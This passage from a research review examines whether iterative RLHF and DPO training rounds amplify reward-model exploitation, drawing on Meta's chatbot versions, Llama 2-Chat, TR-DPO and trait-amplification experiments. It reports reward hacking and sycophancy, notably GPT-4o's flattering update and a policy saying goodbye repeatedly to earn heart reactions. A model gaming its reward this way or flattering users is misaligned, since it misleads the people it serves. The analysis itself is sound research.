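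Both policies trained for the same number of rounds, so the experiment measures the benefit of collecting data in rounds but does not measure the harm of optimizing in rounds. Crowdworkers supplied both the labels and the final judgments, so if they shared a bias, such as a liking for confident answers, a policy that learned to cater to it would be judged to have improved.

New labels also don't help if they don't include examples of the desired behavior. In an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers in order to explore the model's weaknesses. The reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of good answers to difficult requests, and more rounds of the same labels would not have filled that gap.

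### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Newer evidence comes from Meta, which trained 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on human preferences from new batches of conversations, before and after adding each batch to the training data. The table gives the percentage of human choices that the reward model predicted correctly. Guessing would give 50%. In static comparisons, annotators judged answers to finished conversations, and in interactive ones they chatted with the model themselves.

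| New batch | Static, before retraining | Static, after | Interactive, before retraining | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 64.4 |
| November 2024 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 51.0 | 62.8 |
| December 2024 | 61.9 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 66.9 |

On each new batch of interactive conversations, the previous reward model predicted annotators' choices barely better than guessing. Training on the new batch restored its accuracy without reducing it on older batches. A developer who had frozen the reward model in September would have spent the following months optimizing a score only weakly related to those choices.

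The change in the policy may only partly explain this. The product also gained features between batches, and the mix of users and conversations probably shifted. Bai and colleagues found a milder pattern in their final reward model, which had trained on all the data. It predicted 74% of choices between early models' answers, 70% between answers chosen by best-of-n selection, and 67% between answers from the weekly cycle. Better answers are harder to rank even when the reward model has seen similar ones.

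### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar, earlier cycle for Meta's general-purpose chat model, which went through five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators compared answers from recent models in weekly batches, making more than 1.4 million comparisons in total. The researchers updated the reward models as the data arrived. They used only rejection sampling through V4 and then added PPO. Each version started again from the base model's weights.

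To check for exploitation, the researchers had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores agreed well with these ratings overall. They also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. They saw no divergence between this model and their own, and suggested that the regular updates may have prevented it.

This is reassuring about gross exploitation, but the general reward model wasn't fully independent. Its training data and that of the researchers' own reward models both included public preference data, so the models could have learned the same biases.

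The researchers noticed that V3, which they had trained only on answers sampled from V2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. From then on, they included the best answers from all earlier versions in training. They say this largely fixed such problems but give no figures.

The rhyming problem is one of the few plausible cases of harmful compounding in a large published run, though it looks like forgetting rather than exploitation. V3 started from the base weights, so it can't have inherited the weakness through V2's weights and probably inherited it through the data. If V2 rarely wrote good rhymes, its samples contained few for V3 to imitate. Keeping older answers in the training data protects against this kind of inheritance, which restarting from the base weights does not prevent.

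The results for the final model also depend on the judge. Human raters compared the 70-billion-parameter version with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. It won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, so it won 53% of the untied ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, on a different set of prompts, its win rate was above 60%, and it was higher still with Meta's own reward models. The proxy therefore overstated the model's lead. These human ratings cover finished models, so they don't show whether the overstatement grew between V1 and V5. The ratings of online DPO by Guo and colleagues are similarly limited, because they cover only the best-performing model from each method.

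### One round that pushed too hard

The social chatbot has the longest series of versions with human or user scores. For each version, Nie and colleagues started again from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, fine-tuned it on high-scoring answers and other curated data, and made small corrections with DPO. They then ran online reinforcement learning, using online DPO at first and a form of GRPO later. They kept adding to the preference data from one version to the next.

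Before the public launch in July 2024, annotators compared each version with the one before it. The new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of these comparisons. Such small gains can add up. The win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for V3 to 46.2% for V7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, four successive versions that each beat the last about 52% of the time would produce a rise of this size.

The reward model gave the same new versions win rates of 53.6% to 57.6%. Exploitation could explain this pattern in every round, but so could random disagreement among annotators. If the new version's answer were better on 57.6% of prompts and an annotator recognized the better answer 65% of the time, the human win rate would be 52.3%, even with a perfect reward model.

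After the launch, the team tested eight more versions, each for seven days on randomly chosen users. Engagement breadth measured how regularly the average user returned, and engagement depth measured how much people used the chatbot if they used it at all. Seven of the eight versions improved engagement. V11, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

V12 was the exception, with no change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth. A reward model trained on user conversations had scored V12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts, above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored them higher on only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had overfitted to the first reward model. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% per version and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

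One overly strong round explains V12's failure better than damage accumulated over 12 rounds. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 70.7% win rate is more than twice as large a step as a 60% win rate. If the number of rounds had been the problem, V13 to V15 should have been worse still, but all three improved engagement again. The restarts probably helped, since V13 didn't have to begin from V12's weights.

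This is still only one failure. Afterward, the team limited the win rate and revised both the annotation guidelines and the data, so the recovery can't show which change mattered. The team also cites V12 as a reason for not using predictions of user reactions directly in reinforcement learning.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the user-feedback reward more cleanly in a separate experiment at Meta, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI assistant would react to an answer with a heart. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to that score. Each run repeatedly sampled four answers per prompt and trained on the best, for roughly 10,000 steps.

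| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% | +1% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% | −2% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained policies said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. All three runs trained for about the same number of steps, so the stronger weight alone explains the difference.

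The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so a million prompts per version gave roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,100 for the middle version. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.7% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow because it treats every message as independent, although the experiment assigned whole users to a version and one user can send many messages.

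### When users reward the wrong thing

In the heart experiment, the reward model predicted hearts well. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier models, and training against it did increase hearts. The problem was using hearts as a proxy for what users want, so training against a more accurate reward model for hearts might have exploited goodbyes even more efficiently.

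OpenAI encountered a related problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. It also included changes involving memory and newer data. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favorable user results.

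The released model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

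The A/B test failed as a held-out measure because, like the new reward, it was biased toward what users liked in the moment. Users who enjoy agreement can raise the reward for agreement during training and then approve of the resulting model in the test. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process at the time but has since added one.

Nie and colleagues describe how biases arise in thumbs-up data. Users often ignore an early clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained to predict their ratings learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common. Nie and colleagues therefore use the predicted ratings only as an additional score when selecting answers for fine-tuning.

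The GPT-4o case shows how a change in the reward can cause a large shift in one update, but it is not evidence that sycophancy grows over rounds. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since May 2024, but it hasn't published a measure of sycophancy for each of them. It also describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, which gives no reason to think that the April version inherited its behavior from the previous one.

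### Style carried over in the conversation

The chatbot work also suggests how a style can build up even when the weights are reset and the reward model does not score it. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the conversation history, because language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns.

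In production, many of those earlier turns come from the previous version. If V11 uses many emojis, so do the conversations that V12 trains on, and V12 learns to continue the style. This would be compounding in the strict sense, because a single round of strong optimization on the original conversations wouldn't reproduce it. Raising β might slow the drift, but the bias would remain in the prompts.

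Emoji use spiked in V11 and V12, then fell after the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data. This timing is consistent with the earlier guidelines and data having caused the spike, but V12's unusually strong optimization could also have contributed. Emojis don't explain V12's poor results, because V11 also used many and was one of the most successful versions.

Using only old conversations would avoid this problem but reduce engagement. In an A/B test, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on prompts from earlier versions. The team kept recent conversations and cleaned up their style before training.

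Average response length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens across all 15 versions. The team filtered its preference pairs by differences in length and emoji count, and penalized very long responses. Length therefore does not have to grow over many rounds, at least when developers control it and the product calls for short replies.

### Why successive versions are hard to compare

Differences between successive versions are often too small for ordinary human evaluations to detect. If a new version truly wins 52% of comparisons, researchers need about 4,900 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from a tie. The human evaluation of Llama 2-Chat, which was large by research standards, used about 4,000 prompts. Its raters also agreed least when two models were close in quality, as successive versions usually are.

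Noisy labels can hide much of a reward model's improvement, and they could make a real decline between rounds just as hard to see. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in one dataset, then trained a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair. Training raised the model's accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed, but only from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against single labels.

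Conditions also change between rounds. Anthropic's crowdworkers talked to a changing set of models, and Meta revised its annotation questions and added image generation while it was developing its series of chatbots. Image generation alone raised engagement breadth by 1.7% in one A/B test. Testing two versions at the same time on random groups of users removes most of these differences, but a seven-day test is too short to detect annoyance that takes weeks to develop.

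Engagement depth is also misleading without breadth, because it leaves out people who don't use the product at all. Suppose 60 users send ten messages each and 40 users send two, for an average of 6.8. If a new version drives away 20 of the lighter users and changes nothing else, the average rises 18% to 8.0, even though people send fewer messages in total. V11's breadth rose too, so this can't be the only explanation for its gain in depth.

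Published results from successive rounds probably make iterative training look safer than it is. Developers usually evaluate several candidates for each version and release only the best, so a bad round may never be reported. V12 is known because Meta deployed it and chose to describe the failure, and the GPT-4o update is known because millions of people saw it, but there is no comparable record of the candidates that companies rejected.

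More human ratings reduce random error, but they also make raters' shared preference for length, confidence or flattery look more certain. The larger group of users liked OpenAI's April update, but the few testers who had doubts about it were right.

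## Experiments that separate the number of rounds from their strength

In the best-controlled comparison so far, splitting a run into rounds made exploitation milder than in a single run of about the same strength. Human ratings and user data can't provide such a comparison because developers changed the data, reward model and product between versions. The experiments that come closest use small models and change only one or two things, such as the reference policy, each round's starting weights, or the number of rounds that share a fixed amount of data.

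### Reference resets against a smaller β

Earlier work on reasoning models reset the reference model to keep a growing KL penalty from outweighing the reward. If that were the only benefit of resetting, the β/k rule implies that using a smaller β from the start should work equally well.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries. Their frozen reward model was trained on 278,496 pairs labeled by the gold model. They trained the policies with GRPO, which samples new answers at every step whether or not the reference changes, and the policy weights always carried over. In the runs with resets, the current policy became the new reference every 200 gradient steps. Training in rounds differed from continuous training only in these resets and in β, which they tuned separately for each method.

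The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's own.

| Policy | Before training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

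Resets added about 16 points for the smaller model in each family. Among the larger models, they added eight points for Pythia 2.8B and nothing for Qwen 1.5B. Each reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, so the larger policies also had larger reward models. Larger reward models are harder to exploit, so the resets may have had less exploitation to prevent.

Three further comparisons on Pythia 1B help test whether strength explains the difference. In the first, Ackermann and colleagues swept β between 0.03 and 0.08 without resets, a range that in theory covers the equivalents of roughly four to ten rounds at β = 0.3. Lowering β gave lower gold scores than resets did at the same KL from the original model.

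The second comparison matches a run at β = 0.3 with resets to a run at β = 0.06 without them. The run with resets had a higher gold reward at about the same proxy reward. Both runs had taken 1,200 steps at that point, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. The match is slightly off, since 1,200 steps contain six rounds of 200, and six rounds at β = 0.3 correspond to a single run at β = 0.05. But this means the run with resets was nominally optimized more strongly, which should have led to more exploitation.

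In the third setup, the reference stayed at the original model and the penalty weight fell to β/i in round i. Each round then has the same optimum as it would with resets, provided the earlier rounds reached theirs. This schedule did noticeably better than a constant β but worse than resets. Raising the optimization pressure in stages therefore seems to help by itself, and moving the reference seems to help further. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't.

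They also varied the length of the rounds while keeping the total at 1,500 steps. Longer rounds generally gave more gold reward at a given KL. Resetting every 200 steps allows seven full rounds and resetting every 400 allows only three, so more rounds were not better here. The benefit seems to depend on training each round well past the point where the proxy reward stops rising. Resets therefore require a lot of training, and longer training may account for part of the gap in the main table.

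### Does flatness explain the benefit?

Ackermann and colleagues proposed that resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. To test this, they changed the policy's weights slightly in 32 random ways and used the largest drop in proxy reward as the measure of sharpness. They also had the gold model label pairs of the policy's current answers and computed the proxy's prediction loss on those pairs.

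After each reset, the gradient of the proxy reward became large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and sharpness and prediction loss fell with it. The next round therefore began from a policy whose answers the frozen reward model scored more accurately.

The three quantities move together in one run, but accuracy can't be the full explanation, because in the matched pair of runs the policy trained with resets reached higher gold reward even when the proxy's prediction loss was the same.

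A more direct test is to reward flatness itself. Ackermann and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and maximized

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the policy's average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They compared this method with resets on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, labeled the training preferences and also judged the results, shown here as win rates in percent.

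| Training on AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty did best at every size, which supports the flatness account. Resets had no consistent advantage over an ordinary KL penalty, but this was a poor test of them. The runs for the smallest and largest models lasted at most 500 steps, which allows only two resets at the usual interval. Early stopping was also based on the win rate, which hides the late decline that resets are supposed to prevent.

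The results on Reddit summaries also count against the flatness explanation. With Pythia 1B, the best gradient-penalty run had a win rate of 58.4%, lower than ordinary GRPO and almost 20 percentage points lower than GRPO with resets. Each run used only one random seed, and the settings may not have been fully comparable. But if resets helped mainly because of flatness, penalizing sharpness directly should have recovered more of the gain.

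The other result comes from repeating the AlpacaFarm procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each time with a new starting policy and reward model. Resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, compared with 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% for the KL penalty. Resets beat the KL penalty only with the most accurate of the three reward models, but a method that works by avoiding the reward model's errors should help most when there are many errors. Three repeats are too few to settle this, and the summarization results suggest the opposite pattern, since resets helped the smaller models most.

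### Moving the reference over fixed data

GRPO with resets still generates new answers at every step. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, removed that factor too. Their method, TR-DPO, makes one ordinary pass over a fixed preference dataset and changes only the reference. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update blends the two sets of weights after every step:

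reference ← α · policy + (1 − α) · reference

With α = 0.6, the reference lags the policy by only two-thirds of a step on average, so the penalty barely restrains the policy. TR-DPO therefore optimizes harder than DPO at the same β, and a higher score at that β doesn't show that moving the reference is better than lowering β.

The largest gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues report have this problem and two others. With a fine-tuned Llama 3 base model, hard updates every 32 steps raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from DPO's 18.2% to 27.7%, and the Arena-Hard score from 15.9% to 20.2%. But the DPO scores came from an earlier paper with the same setup, and the 32-step interval was the best of five that they tried on AlpacaEval itself.

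Their comparison at equal KL is more informative. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue preferences at several values of β, with and without updates. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, correctness and helpfulness. The methods did about equally well close to the starting model. Farther from it, ordinary DPO declined sooner, while TR-DPO reached a higher peak.

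Ordinary DPO needed β = 0.01 to end at the same KL as TR-DPO with β = 0.03. One pass over this dataset takes about 1,256 steps, so updating the reference model every 512 steps divides it into three rounds, the last one short. The β/k rule gives 0.03/3 = 0.01, which matches the β used for ordinary DPO. At this matched strength, TR-DPO scored clearly higher on quality. It also left more probability on both the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset, so less had moved to answers outside it.

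Gorbatovski and colleagues use the DPO loss to explain why resetting the reference helps. Each pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, which shrinks toward zero as the policy fits the pair. If the policy has started to lower the probability of both answers by then, the loss is too flat to reverse the trend. Resetting the reference restores the weight to 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues had seen DPO move probability onto unseen paths in a toy problem. Updating the reference in that problem reduced the probability of those paths.

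Ackermann and colleagues give a different explanation, which requires a separate reward model with sharp peaks. They suggest that DPO gained so little from resets in their experiments because it has no such model. Gorbatovski and colleagues did report a gain on the same Reddit data, where Pythia 2.8B with hard updates won 47.4% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 42.0%. With 500 prompts, that 5.4-point lead has a standard error of about four points. One pass over the summaries takes only about 573 steps, so an interval of 512 steps would mean a single reset about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate had dropped to roughly an eighth of its peak. The two papers' results on resets may therefore not conflict for this task.

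TR-DPO also gives the only evidence on answer length at comparable KL divergence from the starting model. Its answers were generally shorter than those of ordinary DPO, except in one run with soft updates and the weakest penalty, where the model repeated words.

Without that control, the result can reverse. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3 Instruct, hard updates of the reference raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval by more than nine points but the length-controlled rate by only 2.5, which suggests that the answers got longer. Updating the reference may therefore lengthen answers mainly by letting the policy move farther from its starting point.

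Very frequent updates did harm performance and stability. On the dialogue data, with β fixed at 0.05, a model trained with updates every 64 steps lost 51.0% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and won 29.6%. Models updated every 128 steps performed about as well as DPO, and longer intervals were better. With Llama 3, intervals below 16 steps made training and text generation unstable.

Optimization strength and the moving reference explain this instability equally well. Updating the reference every 64 steps divides the dialogue run into about 20 rounds, which would need a β of about 0.33 to match the nominal pressure of three rounds at 0.05. Without a run at that higher β, we can't tell from this experiment whether frequent resets are harmful in themselves.

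### Continuing from the last model or starting again

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when each round of training continues from the last model. They gave a small Qwen3 model a trait and then trained it repeatedly on preferences for its own answers. The traits were superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), contempt for humanity, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice.

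The first round used 100 pairs in which the preferred answer had the trait. In every later round, the latest model wrote the preferred answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. One version of the experiment continued training from the latest model and also used it as the reference. The other restarted each round from the original model and used that as the reference.

The experiments varied β from 0.025 to 0.4 and the number of pairs per round from 40 to 160. GPT-4o mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 prompts. When training continued, the lucky trait grew at every β with 80 or more pairs per round. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little.

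The strength of each round affected how much damage came with this growth. In the lucky runs, coherence fell sharply at β = 0.025 with 120 or 160 pairs per round, and at β = 0.05 with 160 pairs, but it stayed high in most of the others.

When each round restarted, the traits mostly did not change. The exception was training with 600 pairs per round and no learning rate decay, where the lucky trait grew through the second round and then stopped.

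Continuing the weights looks like the cause, but theory gives a reason for caution. Write u_t(y) = log( π_t(y)/π_0(y) ) for the latest model's drift from the original on answer y. Take any two answers, a and b. The data contain a preferred to b in proportion to π_t(a)·π_0(b), and the reverse in proportion to π_t(b)·π_0(a). The log of the ratio between these is u_t(a) − u_t(b), so the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with u_t as the reward. If each round reached its optimum, the next model's drift would be, up to a constant for each prompt,

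continuing: u_{t+1} = (1 + 1/β) · u_t

restarting: u_{t+1} = (1/β) · u_t

At β = 0.1, each round multiplies the drift by 11 if training continues and by 10 if it restarts. Full optimization would therefore amplify the trait at every β that Roe and colleagues tested, even with restarts.

Restarting must have prevented growth because each round stopped far short of its optimum. With two pairs per gradient step, a round of 40 to 160 pairs lasted only 20 to 80 steps. Continued training accumulates these steps across rounds, while restarting discards them. The same difference in total training complicates Wolf and colleagues' comparison of starting weights.

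The exceptional case is close to a control for this, because a round of 600 pairs has as many gradient steps as five continued rounds of 120, and its learning rate didn't decay. The trait grew, so longer rounds can partly replace continued ones. But the trait then leveled off, whereas continued training kept raising it until it saturated, so the number of steps probably doesn't fully explain the growth. Resetting the reference may account for some of the difference, because it restores each pair's gradient weight to 0.5. The experiment can't test this because the starting weights and the reference always changed together.

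Continuing training from the latest weights isn't enough to cause growth. Roe and colleagues also trained models to imitate their predecessors' chat answers or documents, without any rejected answers. Most traits persisted or faded. Amplification was rare (12 of 270) in the document runs that restarted, and document training that continued from the latest weights produced no significant amplification. Growth in ordinary rejection sampling therefore probably comes from selecting winners rather than from imitation.

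The preferences in the DPO experiment were also artificial. The newer model's answer always counted as the preferred one, as if users liked every increase in the trait, and no reward model or judge compared the answers. A judge that disliked an extreme version of the trait would eventually have reversed the labels. The experiment shows that iterative DPO can make a trait snowball when every label favors it, but it doesn't show that a policy exploits a reward model more in each round.

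### More rounds from the same data

Shen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for T rounds on P new pairs per round, varying T while keeping the total number of pairs, T × P, constant. In every round, the latest model generated the answers and served as the reference, and PairRM ranked the answers.

Using more rounds, with fewer pairs in each, led to higher peak scores and more stable training. Making the rounds even smaller brought only marginal improvements. Shen and colleagues settled on 20,000 pairs per round.

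Each pair appeared only once, so the total number of gradient steps was also about equal, but the strength was not. With the same β in every round and a reset between rounds, splitting the data into three rounds triples the nominal strength, so a single round with a smaller β might have done just as well. Newer answers could also explain the improvement, as the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests. The result is good evidence that dividing a fixed budget into rounds can improve quality, but it doesn't show why.

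Shen and colleagues say that iterative training amplifies length exploitation, but their comparison does not separate the number of rounds from the total amount of training. Their multi-round models gave longer answers than earlier single-round models, and they attributed the difference to the additional training steps. The longer answers could therefore come entirely from accumulated optimization pressure.

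Liu and colleagues tested whether new rounds help more than extra training on the old data. They trained OpenChat for extra epochs on the pairs from round one and found no significant gain in length-controlled win rate after the first epoch. Two rounds on new pairs raised it substantially, with or without a length penalty.

This is a fair argument against repeating old data, but more than the number of rounds changed. Only the later rounds used the policy's own answers, and Starling-RM-34B replaced GPT-4 as the labeler. Liu and colleagues also chose β separately in each round.

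The change in which model wrote the answers could have a large effect. When Shen and colleagues replaced other models' answers with the policy's own in a single round, the trained model's answers grew longer, its length-controlled win rate rose from 20.8% to 23.7%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 13.6% to 17.6%. Some of the improvement in Liu and colleagues' second round, and some of the growth in length when no penalty was applied, might therefore have appeared in a first round that used the policy's own answers.

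Their test of extra epochs also doesn't show that a model can train longer on old data without its answers getting longer. In Park and colleagues' single-round DPO run, answers kept growing through two epochs on fixed data, long after the win rate had stopped improving.

### How much each factor can explain

| Comparison | Held equal | Varied | Result | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues, resets or a smaller β | Frozen reward model, 1,200 steps, roughly equal proxy reward | Reference, with β adjusted | Higher gold reward with resets | Nominal strength matched only approximately |
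| Ackermann and colleagues, resets or β/i | Frozen reward model, theoretical optimum of each round | Reference | β/i beat a constant β, and resets beat both | Rounds may stop before their optimum |
| Ackermann and colleagues, long or short rounds | Frozen reward model, 1,500 steps | Steps between resets | Long rounds generally gave more gold reward at a given KL | Fewer resets also mean less nominal pressure |
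| Gorbatovski and colleagues, TR-DPO or DPO | Fixed data, one epoch, final KL | Reference, with β adjusted | Better quality far from the start, generally shorter answers | AI scores on 150 prompts |
| Roe and colleagues, continue or restart | β and pairs per round | Starting weights and reference | Traits grew when training continued, mostly not with restarts | Total training differs, and the newer answer always wins |
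| Shen and colleagues, many or few rounds | Total pairs, roughly equal steps | Number of rounds | More rounds gave better quality | Nominal pressure and freshness of answers rise with the number of rounds |
| Liu and colleagues, new rounds or extra epochs | Starting model | New or repeated pairs | Only new rounds improved quality | The source of the answers and the labeler also changed |

Total strength is the most likely main cause of exploitation. Single rounds produce the full rise and fall in quality, and no comparison in the table shows a multi-round policy exploiting a reward model more than a single-round policy of matched strength.

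Resetting the reference had the opposite effect in the two comparisons that came closest to matching strength. With Pythia 1B, it raised the gold win rate by as much as 16 points. The gain disappeared with Qwen 1.5B, so 16 points isn't a general estimate. Many published recipes reset the reference without changing β, which allows much stronger optimization. Harm after such a reset is attributable to total optimization strength unless the same harm remains when β is raised.

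We can't tell how much of the exploitation comes from continuing the weights between rounds. Roe and colleagues found a large difference, but the reference and the amount of training changed along with the weights. The GRPO runs with resets also continued the weights, and gold reward still improved, so continuing a healthy policy isn't always harmful. We can't isolate the effect of generating new answers either, because Shen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reset the reference whenever they generated more.

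The evidence leans toward total strength, rather than the number of rounds, as the cause of longer answers. TR-DPO usually gave shorter answers at equal KL, and Shen and colleagues attribute the length growth in their runs to additional steps. But no study in the table reports answer lengths for both several rounds on fresh answers and one round of matched strength, so the contribution of the rounds themselves is unknown.

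Even perfect controls might not assign each factor a fixed percentage, because the factors interact. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best β between 0.2 and 0.4 with reference resets and between 0.03 and 0.08 without them, so the effect of changing β depends on whether the reference moves. None of the seven comparisons included a reward model retrained on the policy's latest answers, so they don't measure how much compounding through retraining contributes.
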